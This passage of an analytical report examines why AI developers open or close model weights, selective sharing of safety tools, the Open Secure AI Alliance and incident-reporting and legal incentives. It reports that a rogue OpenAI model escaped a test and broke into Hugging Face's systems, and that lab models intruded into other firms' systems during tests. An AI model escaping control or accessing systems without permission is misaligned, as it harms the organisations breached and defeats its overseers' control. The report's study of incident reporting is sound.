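|---|---|---|
| 0.169 (the median) | 6.453 − 2.522 = 3.931 | 39% higher |
| 0.432 | 0 | None |
| 0.575 (the maximum) | 6.453 − 8.581 = −2.128 | 16% lower |

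An ordinary open model attracts more developers when its maker opens it further, while one of the best models attracts fewer. Jamison and Yu suggest that the best models are too large for most people to run themselves, so the freedom to alter them matters less. That could explain why more openness would have almost no effect, but it is harder to see why it would drive developers away. Part of the reason may be that the measure counts only developers who publish something built on the model, which leaves out companies that use it through a host and publish nothing.

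The estimates are also less certain than they look. The equation uses 475 observations, but each is one model in one month, and a model's quality and openness never change in the data, so Llama 3.1 in June and Llama 3.1 in July provide nearly the same evidence. Jamison and Yu grouped their error estimates by month, which does not correct for this repetition.

Some scores also contradict the index's own rules. Llama 3.2 3B gets a full mark for its licence, although the rules assign half a mark to Meta's custom Llama licences. DeepSeek-R1 gets half a mark, although it has an MIT licence, which should earn a full mark. Correcting the licence scores would lower Llama's index from about 0.92 to 0.83 and raise R1's from about 0.42 to 0.5. These changes are large relative to the index's typical spread of 0.17.

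A second equation estimates whether developers who build on one model improve the next. Across 62 pairs of successive models, 100 more such developers were associated with a gain of 0.05 in the next model's quality, nearly a third of the median quality. This estimate accounts for the earlier model's quality and the next model's size. But the result is statistically weak, and the average model had only about 24 such developers, which corresponds to a gain of about 0.012.

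### Do future benefits pay for openness?

Jamison and Yu's main result is that the immediate benefits of openness cover less than half of its immediate cost. If so, firms that open their models must expect later benefits, such as better models and more users. This result has a much weaker basis than the adoption equation, because no firm publishes what openness costs it. Jamison and Yu had to calibrate the cost by choosing values that make their model reproduce observed behaviour.

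They first assumed that each developer who adopts a model is worth 2.5 units to the model's owner today, and that owners ignore the future. Under these assumptions, they found that a cost parameter of 105.41 would make the observed levels of openness the most profitable. They then held the costs fixed and estimated how much of them present and future benefits could each account for. The present value of an adopter came out at 0.03 units, about one-eightieth of the value they had assumed to calculate the costs. Future benefits accounted for most of the rest.

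Ideally the second value would go back into the first step, and the calculation would repeat until the two values agreed. Jamison and Yu report that this procedure was too unstable to use. They also report that the measures of present and future benefit are almost proportional to each other, which makes them hard to tell apart.

As a check, Jamison and Yu repeated the exercise with different starting values. Doubling the assumed value of an adopter to 5 doubled the cost parameter, as it would if only the units had changed. Lowering the value to 1 should then have given a cost parameter of about 42, but it gave 0.00155. They describe such differences as changes of scale and say that future benefits remain the larger part either way. However, a drop that large suggests the costs depend on the starting assumption in a way nobody has explained.

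The method also attributes to future benefit whatever present benefits fail to explain about a firm's behaviour. If a lab published because a government encouraged it or because its founder believed in open science, the method would count that motive as expected profit. The sample leaves out every developer that decided openness was not worthwhile.

Jamison and Yu tested the leader's side of the argument by trying to estimate an extra cost of openness for models near the frontier, and the estimate was practically zero. They think the *qO* term had already absorbed the effect, so the study neither confirms nor refutes a separate cost for leaders. When they estimated the present value of adopters for individual companies, only Qwen's was clearly above zero. Qwen's developer, Alibaba, rents out computers, so an immediate gain would make sense, but this estimate depends on the same calibrated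 costs.

### A leader with loyal customers can afford to be open

Leading developers may not always do best by closing their models. In Xu and colleagues' theory, updated in November 2026, openness helps a later competitor, but the developer also has an advantage because customers who use its model learn how to adapt that model family. This makes staying easier than switching, even though their use does not improve the model itself.

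The customer stays if

*kQ* ≥ *η*

where *Q* is the customer's early effort and use, *k* is how much each unit of use teaches, and *η* is the developer's openness. The developer has three strategies worth considering. It can "harvest", with full openness and a high fee, and accept that the customer will leave. It can "defend", keeping the high fee but publishing little enough that the customer stays. Or it can "dominate", charging a low fee so that the customer uses the model heavily, learns a lot and stays even though the developer publishes much more.

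One of the paper's illustrations sets full openness at 1.5 and the two possible fees at 2.5 and 0.5 per unit of use. With those values, the developer's total revenue is:

| Learning, *k* | Harvest | Defend | Dominate | Openness of the best strategy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.15 | 7.81 | 7.31 | 5.94 | 1.50 |
| 0.20 | 7.81 | 7.92 | 7.16 | 0.33 |
| 0.25 | 7.81 | 8.64 | 9.00 | 1.29 |

As learning gets stronger, openness falls sharply and then recovers. A developer that is bound to lose its customers has nothing to lose by publishing everything, and one whose customers are firmly attached can publish a lot. Secrecy helps most between these extremes, where a developer can keep its customers only by making the alternatives harder to use.

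Customers of a marketplace like OpenRouter can switch easily, so *k* is small for them and the theory favours full openness. A company that has spent a year fitting a model to its own data is closer to the bottom row. But nobody has measured *k* for real customers, and the theory assumes that competing models are about equally capable, so it leaves out a leader's main reason to close, which is that its model is better.

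### Meta's changes of policy

Meta has been open, closed and partly open within four years, which makes it the best single case for testing the argument.

| Date | Model | Weights |
|---|---|---|
| February 2023 | LLaMA | For approved researchers, then leaked |
| July 2023 | Llama 2 | Open, with commercial use allowed |
| April 2026 | Muse Spark | Closed |
| August 2026 | Muse Glimmer | Open, Apache 2.0 |
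| 12 October 2026 | Muse Wonder | Closed |
| 15 October 2026 | Muse Spark Open | Open, with commercial restrictions |

The news report *Zuckerberg signals Meta won't open source all of its 'superintelligence' AI models* quotes a 2024 letter in which Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, expected Llama models to become the industry's most advanced from 2025. He did not present openness then as a strategy for companies that are behind. Had Llama taken the lead, Meta would have had to choose between its promise of openness and that lead. Instead it fell behind and set up a costly new AI team. In a later letter, Zuckerberg wrote that superintelligence would raise new safety concerns and that Meta would have to be "careful about what we choose to open source".

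Muse Spark, the new team's first model, fits the argument poorly. Meta kept it closed, although Quartz (2026) reported that an unnamed Meta executive conceded gaps between it and the products of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. The Decoder noted that Meta itself admitted weaknesses in coding and in long autonomous tasks. Meta at first offered a private preview to selected partners instead of selling general access, which made the model more restricted than its rivals' paid ones, as Fortune (2026) pointed out.

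If developers simply opened their models whenever they were behind, Meta would have opened Muse Spark. The rule might still hold if the comparison is with the best freely available model, since Muse Spark could have trailed ChatGPT and still been better than anything people could download. The reports from April compare it only with closed rivals, so they don't settle this. Meta may also have wanted to preserve its options while it prepared to sell access, which it began doing in July. It said from the start that it hoped to open later versions.

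The releases from August onwards fit this pattern better. Muse Glimmer has 30 billion parameters and can run on a personal computer with a single graphics card, so it competes with other small models and takes few customers from Meta's large ones. The same day, 10 August, Meta promised to open a version of the much larger Muse Spark 1.2 in the coming weeks, according to Axios' *Zuckerberg* (2026). Moonshot had published the weights of Kimi K3 two weeks earlier, and Lambert ranks K3 above Muse Spark Open, which is probably the version Meta promised. If so, people could already download a better model than the one Meta was promising to give away.

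Meta made no such promise about its next model. In September, the company would not say whether it would open Muse Spark 1.3 (Constantin, 2026, *Meta's new AI model edges closer to OpenAI and Anthropic*). On 12 October, it introduced Muse Wonder, which it said matched ChatGPT and Claude (Constantin, 2026, *Meta says its new Muse model has reached the AI frontier*). Three days later, Meta released a weaker model, Muse Spark Open, and its AI chief, Alexandr Wang, said "we will generally not open-source our most powerful models" (Constantin, 2026, *Meta opens a weaker AI model while keeping the frontier closed*).

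Constantin contrasts this with a podcast five weeks earlier, in which Zuckerberg called it "quite dangerous" for rivals to train more advanced models and then not release them. The two statements don't necessarily conflict, since a company can release a model to customers without publishing its weights, as Meta did with Muse Wonder. But Zuckerberg's remark still differs from the 2024 letter's prediction that the best model would be open.

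Wang gave safety and capabilities as the two reasons for the policy. It is hard to tell from Meta's releases how much each reason matters, because both lead to the same choices. If people can already download a model as good as Meta's, Meta would lose few sales by releasing another, and the release would add little danger. If Meta's model is far ahead, Meta would lose more sales by releasing it, and the release could help attackers do something new. Meta did give Muse Spark Open additional safety training, which would make little sense if it cared only about sales. Zuckerberg has promised that Meta's independent board will approve the safety criteria for releases and review whether models meet them. If the board published its reviews, outsiders could see whether Meta had withheld a model that met the criteria, which would suggest commercial reasons.

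Meta also had a reason to open Muse Spark that has little to do with its distance from the frontier. A follower that wants to set the standard for American open models has to publish before other followers do. Lambert finds that Western open models get far more use than Chinese ones of the same size and performance. Muse Spark Open was behind the best Chinese models but well ahead of every other American open model, so Meta was the leader for customers who wanted an American one. Reflection, an American lab, and Mistral announced models the same week, but Meta published stronger weights before either had published any. Wang said that most of the world's AI will run on open models and that these should be American.

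### OpenAI and gpt-oss

OpenAI published its early language models, including GPT-2, which was mainly useful for research. But it kept GPT-3 closed and sold access to it. Habibi notes that GPT-3 was far more advanced than the open models of the time. This is consistent with the argument that developers close their models when they are ahead.

In August 2025 OpenAI published gpt-oss under the Apache 2.0 licence but kept its flagship models proprietary. Xu and colleagues cite this as evidence that a company's openness varies between products as well as over time. For years Google had already been opening smaller models and keeping its largest ones closed. A developer can therefore be a leader and a follower at once, so the argument works better for individual models than for whole companies. By 2025 Meta, Alibaba, DeepSeek and Mistral were all giving away capable models, so OpenAI had less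 to lose by releasing one than it would have had by opening GPT-3.

It is less clear what OpenAI gained. The many downloads of gpt-oss bring in no revenue by themselves. Jamison and Yu include OpenAI in their data but give no separate estimate for it. The open models might lead customers to OpenAI's paid ones, or keep them from building on Qwen. They might also take some sales from OpenAI's cheaper paid models. Finding out would require comparing what gpt-oss users bought before and after its release.

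### Chinese labs that are short of chips

American export rules limit the advanced chips that Chinese companies can buy, and a lab with too few chips loses less by publishing its weights. Suppose a lab can serve 1 million subscribers but 3 million people want to subscribe. If it publishes the weights and 1 million of those people go to other hosts, the lab still has twice as many willing subscribers as it can serve. Its sales would fall only if more than 2 million left. The hosts' customers also become familiar with the lab's models, while the hosts pay for the computers.

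Moonshot was in a similar position, with too few computers to meet demand for K3. Its reseller clause also lets it try to earn money from computers it doesn't own.

However, a lab with too many customers could raise its prices until only 1 million remained. Once other hosts offer the same model, the lab can't charge much more than they do, so a shortage of chips reduces the loss from opening but doesn't remove it. The timing also counts against this explanation, because Moonshot had opened K2 a year before K3 and already had a policy of publishing its weights when the shortage came. Alibaba has also opened many models, even though it rents out computers itself. A better test would be whether labs publish less after they get more chips.

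Chinese labs have another reason to publish their models, which is that some foreign customers don't trust them with data. A foreign bank may refuse to send its documents to a company in Beijing but be willing to run that company's model on its own machines. The lab could not sell such a customer a hosted service, so it loses no sale there by publishing the weights and may earn a licence fee. Alibaba's chairman made a similar appeal to European customers in October 2026. According to Constantin, he told an audience in Turin that open source was Europe's only route to independence.

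These reasons help explain the cases that fit the leader and follower argument worst. A lab that publishes a model better than every earlier open one gives up a lead over the best free alternative, and Habibi's estimates imply that such releases are less likely. Chinese labs have nevertheless made them repeatedly. If a lab cannot serve more customers, or cannot persuade foreign ones to use its service, keeping the model closed would waste much of that lead. Mistral, by contrast, has long trailed the frontier, yet it put its Mistral Large model of November 2024 under a non-commercial research licence. It has no larger business to support it, so even a follower's modest sales may be too valuable to risk.

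### How far open models trail closed ones

The size of a closed developer's lead determines how much it would lose by opening its models. In August 2026, Reuters wrote that Kimi K3, Alibaba's Qwen3.8-Max and DeepSeek's V4-Flash rivalled the top American systems (carried by BNN Bloomberg as *Meta launches new AI model as Zuckerberg champions open-weight push*).

Lambert's comparison from mid-October is more cautious. On standard benchmarks, Muse Wonder was behind only Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 and about level with OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and Google's Gemini 4 Argon. All four are closed, and every open model ranked below them. K3 and Z.AI's GLM-5.3 led the open models, followed by a group that included Muse Spark Open, which was near DeepSeek's V4.1 Flash and above the older GLM-5.2. Without Muse Spark Open and Reflection's new model, Beam, more than 20 Chinese open models would have been better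 than the best Western one. Lambert estimates that the two releases roughly halved the gap between American and Chinese open models.

Benchmarks don't measure everything customers want. After a rogue OpenAI model broke into Hugging Face's systems, Hugging Face used a Chinese open model in its defence because the closed models restricted cybersecurity work. The open model was weaker but more useful for that job, so the closed developers' lead on benchmarks didn't help them. The more customers there are with needs like this, the smaller a leader's real advantage is, and the less it would lose by opening its models.

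The gap between closed and free models also depends on what developers decide to publish. When Moonshot released K3, the best free model improved, so Meta gained less by keeping Muse Spark closed. If Moonshot, Z.AI and Alibaba stopped publishing their best models, later closed models would be further ahead of the free ones, and Meta would have more to lose by opening its next model.

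## Sharing safety tools and incident reports instead of models

A lab that would lose too much by publishing its model's weights can still publish the filter that screens the model's answers, the tests it runs before a release, or its incident reports. Management researchers call this selective revealing, in which a firm deliberately shares some of its knowledge with everyone, including competitors, and keeps the rest private.

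Joachim Henkel studied the practice in *Selective Revealing in Open Innovation Processes* (2006), a survey of 268 developers who worked with embedded Linux, the version of the free operating system used in devices such as routers. The Linux licence requires a device maker to give its modified code to customers who receive the device, but not to contribute it to the public project. On average, firms still published about half of the code they wrote. They tended to hold back the code that set their products apart and to publish general code that outsiders might fix or extend. Small firms, which needed outside help most, published more.

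*Cui Bono?* (2013), by Oliver Alexy, Gerard George and Ammon Salter, distinguishes between revealing solutions and revealing problems. A firm reveals a solution hoping that others will build on it and move the industry towards the firm's own methods, and reveals a problem hoping that others will help solve it. A safety filter is a solution, while an incident report mostly describes a problem. Labs have been much more willing to share filters than incident reports.

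### Why a filter costs less to share than a model

The main drawbacks for a lab of publishing model weights are lost sales and help to rivals. Both are small for a safety filter, because few labs earn much from selling filters and a rival that copies one saves only some engineering work.

A company gives up even less by sharing a file format, because a format is useful only if other people adopt it. Hugging Face developed Safetensors, a format for storing model weights. Files in some older formats can hide a program that runs when someone opens them, and Safetensors prevents this. Hugging Face distributes millions of files from strangers, so it benefits whenever an uploader chooses the safer format. According to NVIDIA's *Industry Leaders Unite in Open Secure AI Alliance*, Hugging Face has offered Safetensors to the PyTorch Foundation, which looks after widely used software for training models.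 Hugging Face would lose some control over the format, but competitors can rely on it more comfortably if Hugging Face cannot change it alone.

A lab that shares its safety tools also gets help maintaining them. People constantly find new ways around filters, and a filter with many users has more people to report failures and write fixes. If customers come to expect a lab's test suite, the lab already knows how to pass it, while its rivals have to adapt. Publishing also helps with recruitment, since many researchers want outsiders to see their work. An accident at one lab can cause every lab to lose customers or lead to stricter rules, so a lab benefits when its competitors have good safeguards.

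Sharing a filter creates a security risk, because an attacker with a copy can try millions of requests in private until one gets through. Published tests have a different weakness. A developer can train a model on the questions, which makes its score meaningless. The security risk of sharing filters may be why Anthropic released Petri, a testing tool, in October 2025 but did not release its "constitutional classifiers", filters against dangerous requests, when it described them in a paper earlier that year.

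### What the labs have released

Most large Western developers have published at least one safety tool.

| Developer | Tool | First release | Purpose |
|---|---|---|---|
| Meta | Llama Guard | December 2023 | Labels requests and answers as safe or unsafe |
| Microsoft | PyRIT | February 2024 | Automates attempts to make a model misbehave |
| Google | ShieldGemma | July 2024 | Detects several kinds of harmful text |
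| OpenAI | gpt-oss-safeguard | October 2025 | Judges content against a policy the user writes |
| Anthropic | Petri | October 2025 | Uses one model to test another in simulated conversations |
| Mistral | Shieldstral | August 2026 | Detects unsafe content in more than one medium |

OpenAI's gpt-oss-safeguard suits communities that have their own rules. Most classifiers learn a fixed list of harms in training, so a forum with different rules would have to retrain the classifier. With gpt-oss-safeguard, the forum can rewrite its policy and apply the new version immediately. But the model reasons through the policy for each item, which makes it slower and more expensive to run than a small classifier.

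Free tools reduce the work that safety practices require, but open communities may still lose users by adopting those practices. In the earlier example, even if a tool reduced the volunteer's testing time to zero, the test would still not be worthwhile, because the loss of users would outweigh its benefit. Shared tools therefore help most where users don't mind the safeguard, as with a safer file format, and least where users would leave to avoid it, as with a filter.

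### The Hugging Face intrusion and the Open Secure AI Alliance

When the rogue OpenAI model broke into Hugging Face's systems in July 2026, the safeguards on closed models blocked Hugging Face's analysis of the attack because they could not distinguish defenders from attackers. Hugging Face then ran Z.AI's open-weight GLM-5.2 on its own computers, analysed more than 17,000 of the intruder's actions and contained the intrusion. A week later, OpenAI disclosed its model's role and said the model had escaped from a test (SiliconANGLE, *Tech industry leaders join to form Open Secure AI Alliance*, 2026).

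NVIDIA launched the Open Secure AI Alliance on 27 July and used the intrusion as its main example. It argues that defenders need AI they can inspect, change and run on their own machines. noze's *Open Secure AI Alliance* (2026), a commentary by an Italian company that sells software for controlling AI, calls the incident the first public, documented case of a closed model harming a defender. noze admits it is not neutral, since the alliance supports its business case.

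The example is a good reason for security teams to have a capable model that will not refuse to help. Closed labs could meet part of this need by giving vetted teams a less restricted version. But a team would need approval before an attack began and would still have to send sensitive records to the lab. Open weights avoid both problems, but they also give attackers the same freedom. Matias and Zhang (2026), in *Incident Reporting Beyond Frontier Models*, point to a June 2026 demonstration by University of Toronto researchers that downloadable models could power a worm, a program that spreads by itself from device to device.

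The intrusion is also a better argument for publishing model weights than for sharing most of what the alliance shares. Hugging Face needed a strong model, and the one it used came from a Chinese developer that is not on NVIDIA's list of members. Alibaba, DeepSeek and Moonshot are not on the list either.

The alliance began with 37 named organisations, including NVIDIA, Microsoft, IBM and Hugging Face. By 4 August it had more than 120, according to NVIDIA's *AI Leaders Propose SAFE Guidelines for Cybersecurity Transparency*, and Amazon and Visa were among the new members. OpenAI and Anthropic did not join. The Stack reports that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said the reason was concern about open-weight models being used as weapons, and that he called for mandatory safety testing of all models. Google is also missing from NVIDIA's list.

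These three companies do work with NVIDIA elsewhere. All four helped found the Coalition for Secure AI in July 2024, under the standards body OASIS Open. The coalition works on AI supply chain security, preparing defenders for AI-related threats, and governance. The four companies also support Akrites, which the Linux Foundation (2026) launched in June to handle reports of flaws in critical open-source software, using engineers and money from its members. Neither group focuses on arguing for open weights, which may be why both sides support them.

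The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape* reports that the three companies are also planning their own standards body, without government oversight. They hope to launch it by early 2027. A firm can influence a standard only if it helps write it, so firms have a reason to start rival groups. A small developer could then face two sets of expectations and have little say in either.

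### Is the alliance marketing?

noze points out that most of the contributions in the launch announcement already existed. They included Safetensors and SPIFFE/SPIRE, a system for checking the identity of software, to which HPE contributes. NVIDIA did publish a new research framework, NOOA, that makes the behaviour of AI agents easier to test and trace. But the alliance had no joint roadmap, detailed governance structure or product built by several members together.

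NVIDIA's August list is longer and more mixed. Mistral released Shieldstral that day under Apache 2.0, and Capital One published VulnHunter, which looks for security flaws in code. Other entries are closer to advertising. CrowdStrike describes an NVIDIA model that CrowdStrike is adapting for its own product, and Akamai offers insights from its research reports. The list does not show that any member released something because of the alliance, and firms often save announcements for a large conference like Black Hat, which opened that week.

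Governance has improved since the launch. Vaughan-Nichols (2026), in *NVIDIA’s Open Secure AI Alliance Moves to Linux Foundation*, found it troubling that NVIDIA largely directed the group. On 2 September, NVIDIA handed it to the Linux Foundation, a non-profit that already hosts many projects shared by competitors. Vaughan-Nichols expects companies to contribute more readily now that they no longer have to fear NVIDIA's control. NVIDIA still has a commercial interest, since wider use of open AI sells chips, and it also urged governments in its launch statement not to restrict open models.

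There is much less evidence about use. NVIDIA reports that Uber's system for detecting dangerous agent behaviour handles more than 200,000 agent sessions a day on 30,000 devices, but these appear to be Uber's own. Safetensors has many outside users, but it had them before the alliance existed. noze proposes to judge the alliance after six months by whether it has released anything made by more than one member. Five members helped draft the closest candidate so far, a proposal for exchanging incident reports.

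### What SAFE would require

Under the proposed Shared AI Findings Exchange (SAFE), members would report to a neutral body, which would look for failures that recur across companies and recommend ways to prevent them. Axios' *Tech companies propose tracking rogue AI agents* (2026) lists the main events that members would have to report, including an AI system getting into another organisation's computers without permission, exposing confidential information, or continuing to probe a live system after its operator suspects that it has no permission. Members would also report some near misses. They would have to report even if they believed that the system was in a simulation.

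The draft sets these deadlines:

- Members notify affected organisations as soon as possible. Cybersecurity Dive adds a limit of 72 hours for telling customers about a credible exposure of their data.
- They send SAFE a confidential first report within four business days.
- They publish a preliminary factual report within 30 days, where security and legal constraints allow.
- They give an update on repairs within 90 days.

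Members would also have to keep detailed records, such as the instructions an agent received, the tools it used and the permissions it had. Virtualization & Cloud Review's *NVIDIA-Founded Open Secure AI Alliance Moves to Linux Foundation* (2026) describes recommendations that might follow from these records. For agents that reach real systems by mistake, they include blocking network connections by default and automatically stopping an agent when its permissions are unclear. If members adopted such controls, SAFE would also change how they run agents.

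The requirements suit companies with security staff. A volunteer who publishes a fine-tuned model usually has no records of what other people do with it, and could hardly investigate an incident within four business days. The draft therefore also invites the companies that run and host models, which are more likely to have those records. SAFE would still miss many incidents involving models that people run at home.

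Nobody has tested any of this yet. The Open Secure AI Alliance published the draft on 4 August, and its website, *AI security has to be built in the open*, still lists SAFE as a request for comments.

### Why firms keep incidents to themselves

An incident report gives rivals little that helps them build a better model. The reporting firm mainly faces embarrassment and the risk of lawsuits or penalties, while other firms get most of the benefit because they can avoid the same mistake.

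Suppose two labs, A and B, have each had an incident that the other could learn from. A lab that reports its incident loses 5 units, and the other lab gains 8. Each cell below shows lab A's result, then lab B's.

| | B reports | B stays silent |
|---|---|---|
| **A reports** | 3, 3 | −5, 8 |
| **A stays silent** | 8, −5 | 0, 0 |

If B reports, A gets 8 by staying silent and 3 by reporting. If B stays silent, A gets 0 by staying silent and −5 by reporting. Silence is better for A in both cases, and the same is true for B. Both stay silent and get 0, although each would get 3 if both reported.

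Confidentiality reduces what a lab loses by reporting. Suppose a neutral body removes the labs' names, which lowers the loss from 5 to 1. If both labs report, each now gets 7. But each would get 8 if it stayed silent while the other reported, so silence is still the better choice. Confidentiality would be enough only if reporting also brought the reporter a benefit of more than 1. The reporter might get useful advice about its own fault, for example, or prevent an accident at the other lab that would drive customers away from both labs.

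With reciprocity, a lab can read reports only if it files its own. A silent lab then gets 0 whatever the other does. If *p* is the chance that the other lab reports and *c* is the cost of reporting, reporting pays when

8*p* > *c*

If reporting has a cost of 5, a lab should report only if it thinks the other lab is at least 63% likely to report too. If the cost is 1, 13% is enough. Confidentiality and reciprocity therefore work much better together than either does alone. Even with both in place, the two labs may stay silent if each expects the other to.

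Reciprocity is hard to enforce because a lab that hides an incident looks the same as a lab that has not had one. Shutting out every lab that reports nothing would punish careful labs, and a lab could keep its access by reporting only trivial faults. SAFE's duty to notify affected organisations would help, since a notified organisation would know if the lab then failed to report the incident to SAFE. However, people outside the lab may never learn about a near miss.

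### What existing exchanges offer

The Frontier Model Forum, an industry group, already runs a confidential exchange of safety information under an agreement its member firms signed in March 2025. Six companies have taken part in the pilot: Amazon, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. The Forum's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* limits the exchange to information about flaws in a model or its safeguards, threats such as attempts to steal or manipulate a model, and dangerous capabilities such as helping to develop biological weapons. Recipients may use the information only for safety and security.

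This is a good setting for reciprocity because the group is small, its members expect to keep dealing with one another, and each has something to offer. The Forum reports "concrete safety and security improvements" after the first year but gives no examples or numbers, so outsiders cannot tell whether members share their own failures or mainly warn each other about attackers. Open communities get little from an exchange among six large companies, although the Forum plans to admit more developers and distribute more safety tools.

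SAFE would be open to many more organisations, but it offers weaker protection. Its first reports are confidential, yet members would normally publish a factual account within a month. Axios notes that SAFE also has no formal safe harbour (a promise that firms will not face certain penalties for what they disclose). SAFE's designers modelled it on NASA's confidential reporting system for aviation, under which the American aviation regulator generally waives penalties for pilots who promptly report an unintentional violation. SAFE cannot promise this because it has no power over regulators or courts.

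Julien Soriano, an NVIDIA security executive, told Axios there had been "very little pushback" to the proposal. That is encouraging, but many of the alliance's members sell security products or business software and would probably learn more from other firms' reports than they would have to reveal. Participation by labs whose agents cause serious incidents would be stronger evidence of support. Cybersecurity Dive has questioned how much support SAFE will get without OpenAI and Anthropic, whose models both broke into other companies' systems during tests.

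Both labs have nevertheless disclosed incidents without SAFE. Matias and Zhang report that after OpenAI's disclosure, developers found similar incidents at other firms that nobody had previously discovered or disclosed. A single report can be this valuable because other labs learn from it what to look for in their own records. OpenAI's disclosure probably also made it less embarrassing for other labs to follow. But OpenAI had less freedom to stay silent than the labs in the table, because Hugging Face already knew about the break-in and was investigating it.

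Reporting laws have not filled the gap. GovAI's *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes* notes that the public learned of recent incidents from independent researchers and voluntary disclosures, including some by companies that AI agents had breached. It recommends making near misses reportable and testing safe harbours for firms that report early and candidly. The Frontier Model Forum warns that broad reporting duties could backfire if firms must also report to a regulator whatever they share with other labs. Firms might then report more to an official register but share less with each other, even though the private exchange is more useful.

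### Does competition law stand in the way?

American law forbids agreements between competitors that unreasonably restrain trade. Courts treat some agreements, such as price fixing, as automatically illegal, and weigh the benefits of most others against their harms. Felstead (2026), in *How Antitrust Can Promote AI Safety Collaborations*, argues that safety collaborations could usually pass this test, but that labs may avoid collaborating anyway because an investigation is expensive and embarrassing. In 2025 OpenAI and Anthropic tested each other's models, but only ones already public. Felstead suggests that fear of regulators may have kept them from including unreleased models. They may also have wanted to protect trade secrets.

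The law has recently become less clear. In December 2024, the Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission withdrew guidelines describing which kinds of collaboration were unlikely to cause legal trouble. They were working on new ones by July 2026, according to the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *The Prompt* (2026). A 2015 law protects companies that exchange information about cybersecurity threats. That law might cover a report on how an AI agent broke into a server, but it less clearly covers research into why the agent tried to break in.

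A bill in Congress would settle some of these doubts. *Antitrust Uncertainty and AI Security Collaboration* (Schnabel and Crane, 2026) presents it as a way to stop competition law from deterring legitimate work on AI security. According to *AI Safety Regulation Pushed by OpenAI and Anthropic* (Mills, 2026), Senators Banks and Schiff back the bill, which would create a narrow exemption for labs that share information about threats.

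The labs have also made a much broader request, for permission to agree on limits to AI development. Such an agreement would restrict what competitors produce, which competition law treats especially strictly. Law360's *FTC Chair Wary Of AI's Dual Push For Regs, Antitrust Shield* reports that FTC chair Andrew Ferguson doubted the companies' sincerity. The Trump administration called the request "moat-digging", and *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier* (Hanley and Rao, 2026) calls it a ruse.

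These objections are much weaker against sharing incident reports, because a lab that tells its rivals about a fault is not agreeing to produce less or charge more. Miller argues in *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate* that existing law leaves more room for joint safety work than the debate suggests. The Frontier Model Forum's exchange supports this view. Its members have shared information since 2025 without a new antitrust exemption, although they first had to build legal safeguards.

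A narrow exemption could make sharing cheaper for smaller firms that cannot afford such safeguards. It would not protect firms from embarrassment or from claims by people an incident has harmed. A safe harbour against regulators' penalties would reduce a firm's costs further and could still let victims sue. If it also blocked victims' claims, firms would report more readily but have less reason to prevent incidents.

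## Public funding, legal exemptions and the threat of restrictions

A safe harbour for incident reports would encourage firms to share by removing a penalty. The European Union already encourages open models similarly, by exempting their developers from some duties in its AI Act. Governments can also pay for training on condition that the developer publishes the model. They can discourage release by making developers liable for later misuse or by threatening to restrict open models. In the labs' decision rule, an exemption or a grant adds to the immediate gain from release, *G*₀, and liability adds to *L*.

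### What an open model escapes under EU law

The AI Act puts duties on the provider of a general-purpose AI model, usually the company that developed it. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, a model normally counts as general-purpose if its training took more than 10²³ arithmetic operations and it can generate text, speech, images or video. Providers of models with "systemic risk" have further duties. As the Commission uses the term, systemic risk includes risks to safety and fundamental rights, and the risk of people losing control of the model. The law presumes that a model has systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations.

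| Duty | Closed model | Open model | Any model with systemic risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keep technical documentation, including test results, for regulators | Yes | No | Yes |
| Inform companies that build the model into their products | Yes | No | Yes |
| Appoint an EU representative, if based elsewhere | Yes | No | Yes |
| Have a policy for complying with copyright law | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Publish a summary of the training content | Yes | Yes | Yes |
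| Notify the Commission and take steps to make the model safe and secure | No | No | Yes |

In its July 2025 guidelines, the European Commission (2025) explains that open developers must still meet the two duties about copyright and training content because publishing a model does not necessarily reveal much about its training data or how the developer complied with copyright law.

The EU's 2026 amendments to the Act, known as the Digital Omnibus, left the exemption in place. The European Commission's *Article 53* page shows the text as of 27 July 2026 and marks no changes to this article.

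### Which licences and business models qualify

For a model to count as open source under EU law, its developer must publish the weights, a description of the architecture, and information about using the model, including its capabilities and limitations. The developer can keep the training code and data private, so a model that meets the EU requirements can still fail the Open Source Initiative's definition.

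The licence must let anyone obtain, use, modify and redistribute the model for free. It can require people to credit the original developer or to share altered versions on the same terms. It can also forbid uses that pose a significant risk to public safety, security or fundamental rights, if the restriction is proportionate. But the European Commission rules out licences that allow only non-commercial use, that require extra permission above a certain number of users, or that require payment for use beyond a certain scale. Apache 2.0 would meet these criteria, but the reseller-fee licences of Kimi K3, MiniMax M3 and Muse Spark Open would not.

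The Commission also defines charging money broadly. A developer loses the exemption if it offers the model only on its own paid website, or on a free website that shows advertisements. It also loses the exemption if it makes users buy support before they can get the model, or collects their personal data for anything except security. It can sell optional services or a premium version with extra features, as long as the free model remains fully usable. A company that gives a model away to sell chips or consulting can therefore keep the exemption, but one that charges cloud companies for the model cannot. A developer that sells access for ten days before publishing the weights would presumably have no exemption until it published them.

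Most people who fine-tune models gain nothing from the exemption because the duties don't apply to them in the first place. The guidelines treat them as providers only if their changes use more than about a third of the computation that went into training the original model. Even then, they have to document only their changes, unless the original is a model with systemic risk, in which case they take on the full set of duties. The Commission acknowledged that few modifications were large enough to count.

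The exemption is also too small to persuade many labs to open their models. Suppose it saves a developer the $500,000 that the documents and the representative would cost. A company that expects to lose $20 million in sales by publishing its weights would still keep them closed, and a university that wanted to publish would do so without the saving. The exemption saves nothing for developers of the largest models, which are often the most profitable to keep closed.

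The exemption could more easily affect the choice of licence. A company that has already decided to publish a small model might use Apache 2.0 instead of a custom licence to qualify. Alibaba and Meta both chose Apache 2.0 for small models in 2026, but they had little hosting revenue to lose by doing so. They might have made the same choice without the EU law, whose effect on licensing nobody has measured.

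### A game about the definition of open source

A regulator could offer a larger reward or ask for more openness in return. *A Formal Model of the Economic Impacts of AI Openness Regulation* (Qiu, Laufer and colleagues, 2025) models the effects as a game. The regulator first announces how open a model must be to count as open source (the threshold, *θ*) and the regulatory cost of falling short (the penalty, *p*). Two players then respond. One has developed a general-purpose model, and the other is a specialist who might adapt it, for example for use in hospitals.

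1. The developer and the specialist agree on how to divide the revenue.
2. The developer chooses a level of openness, *ω*, from 0 (not released) to 1 (fully open).
3. The specialist decides how much to improve the model.

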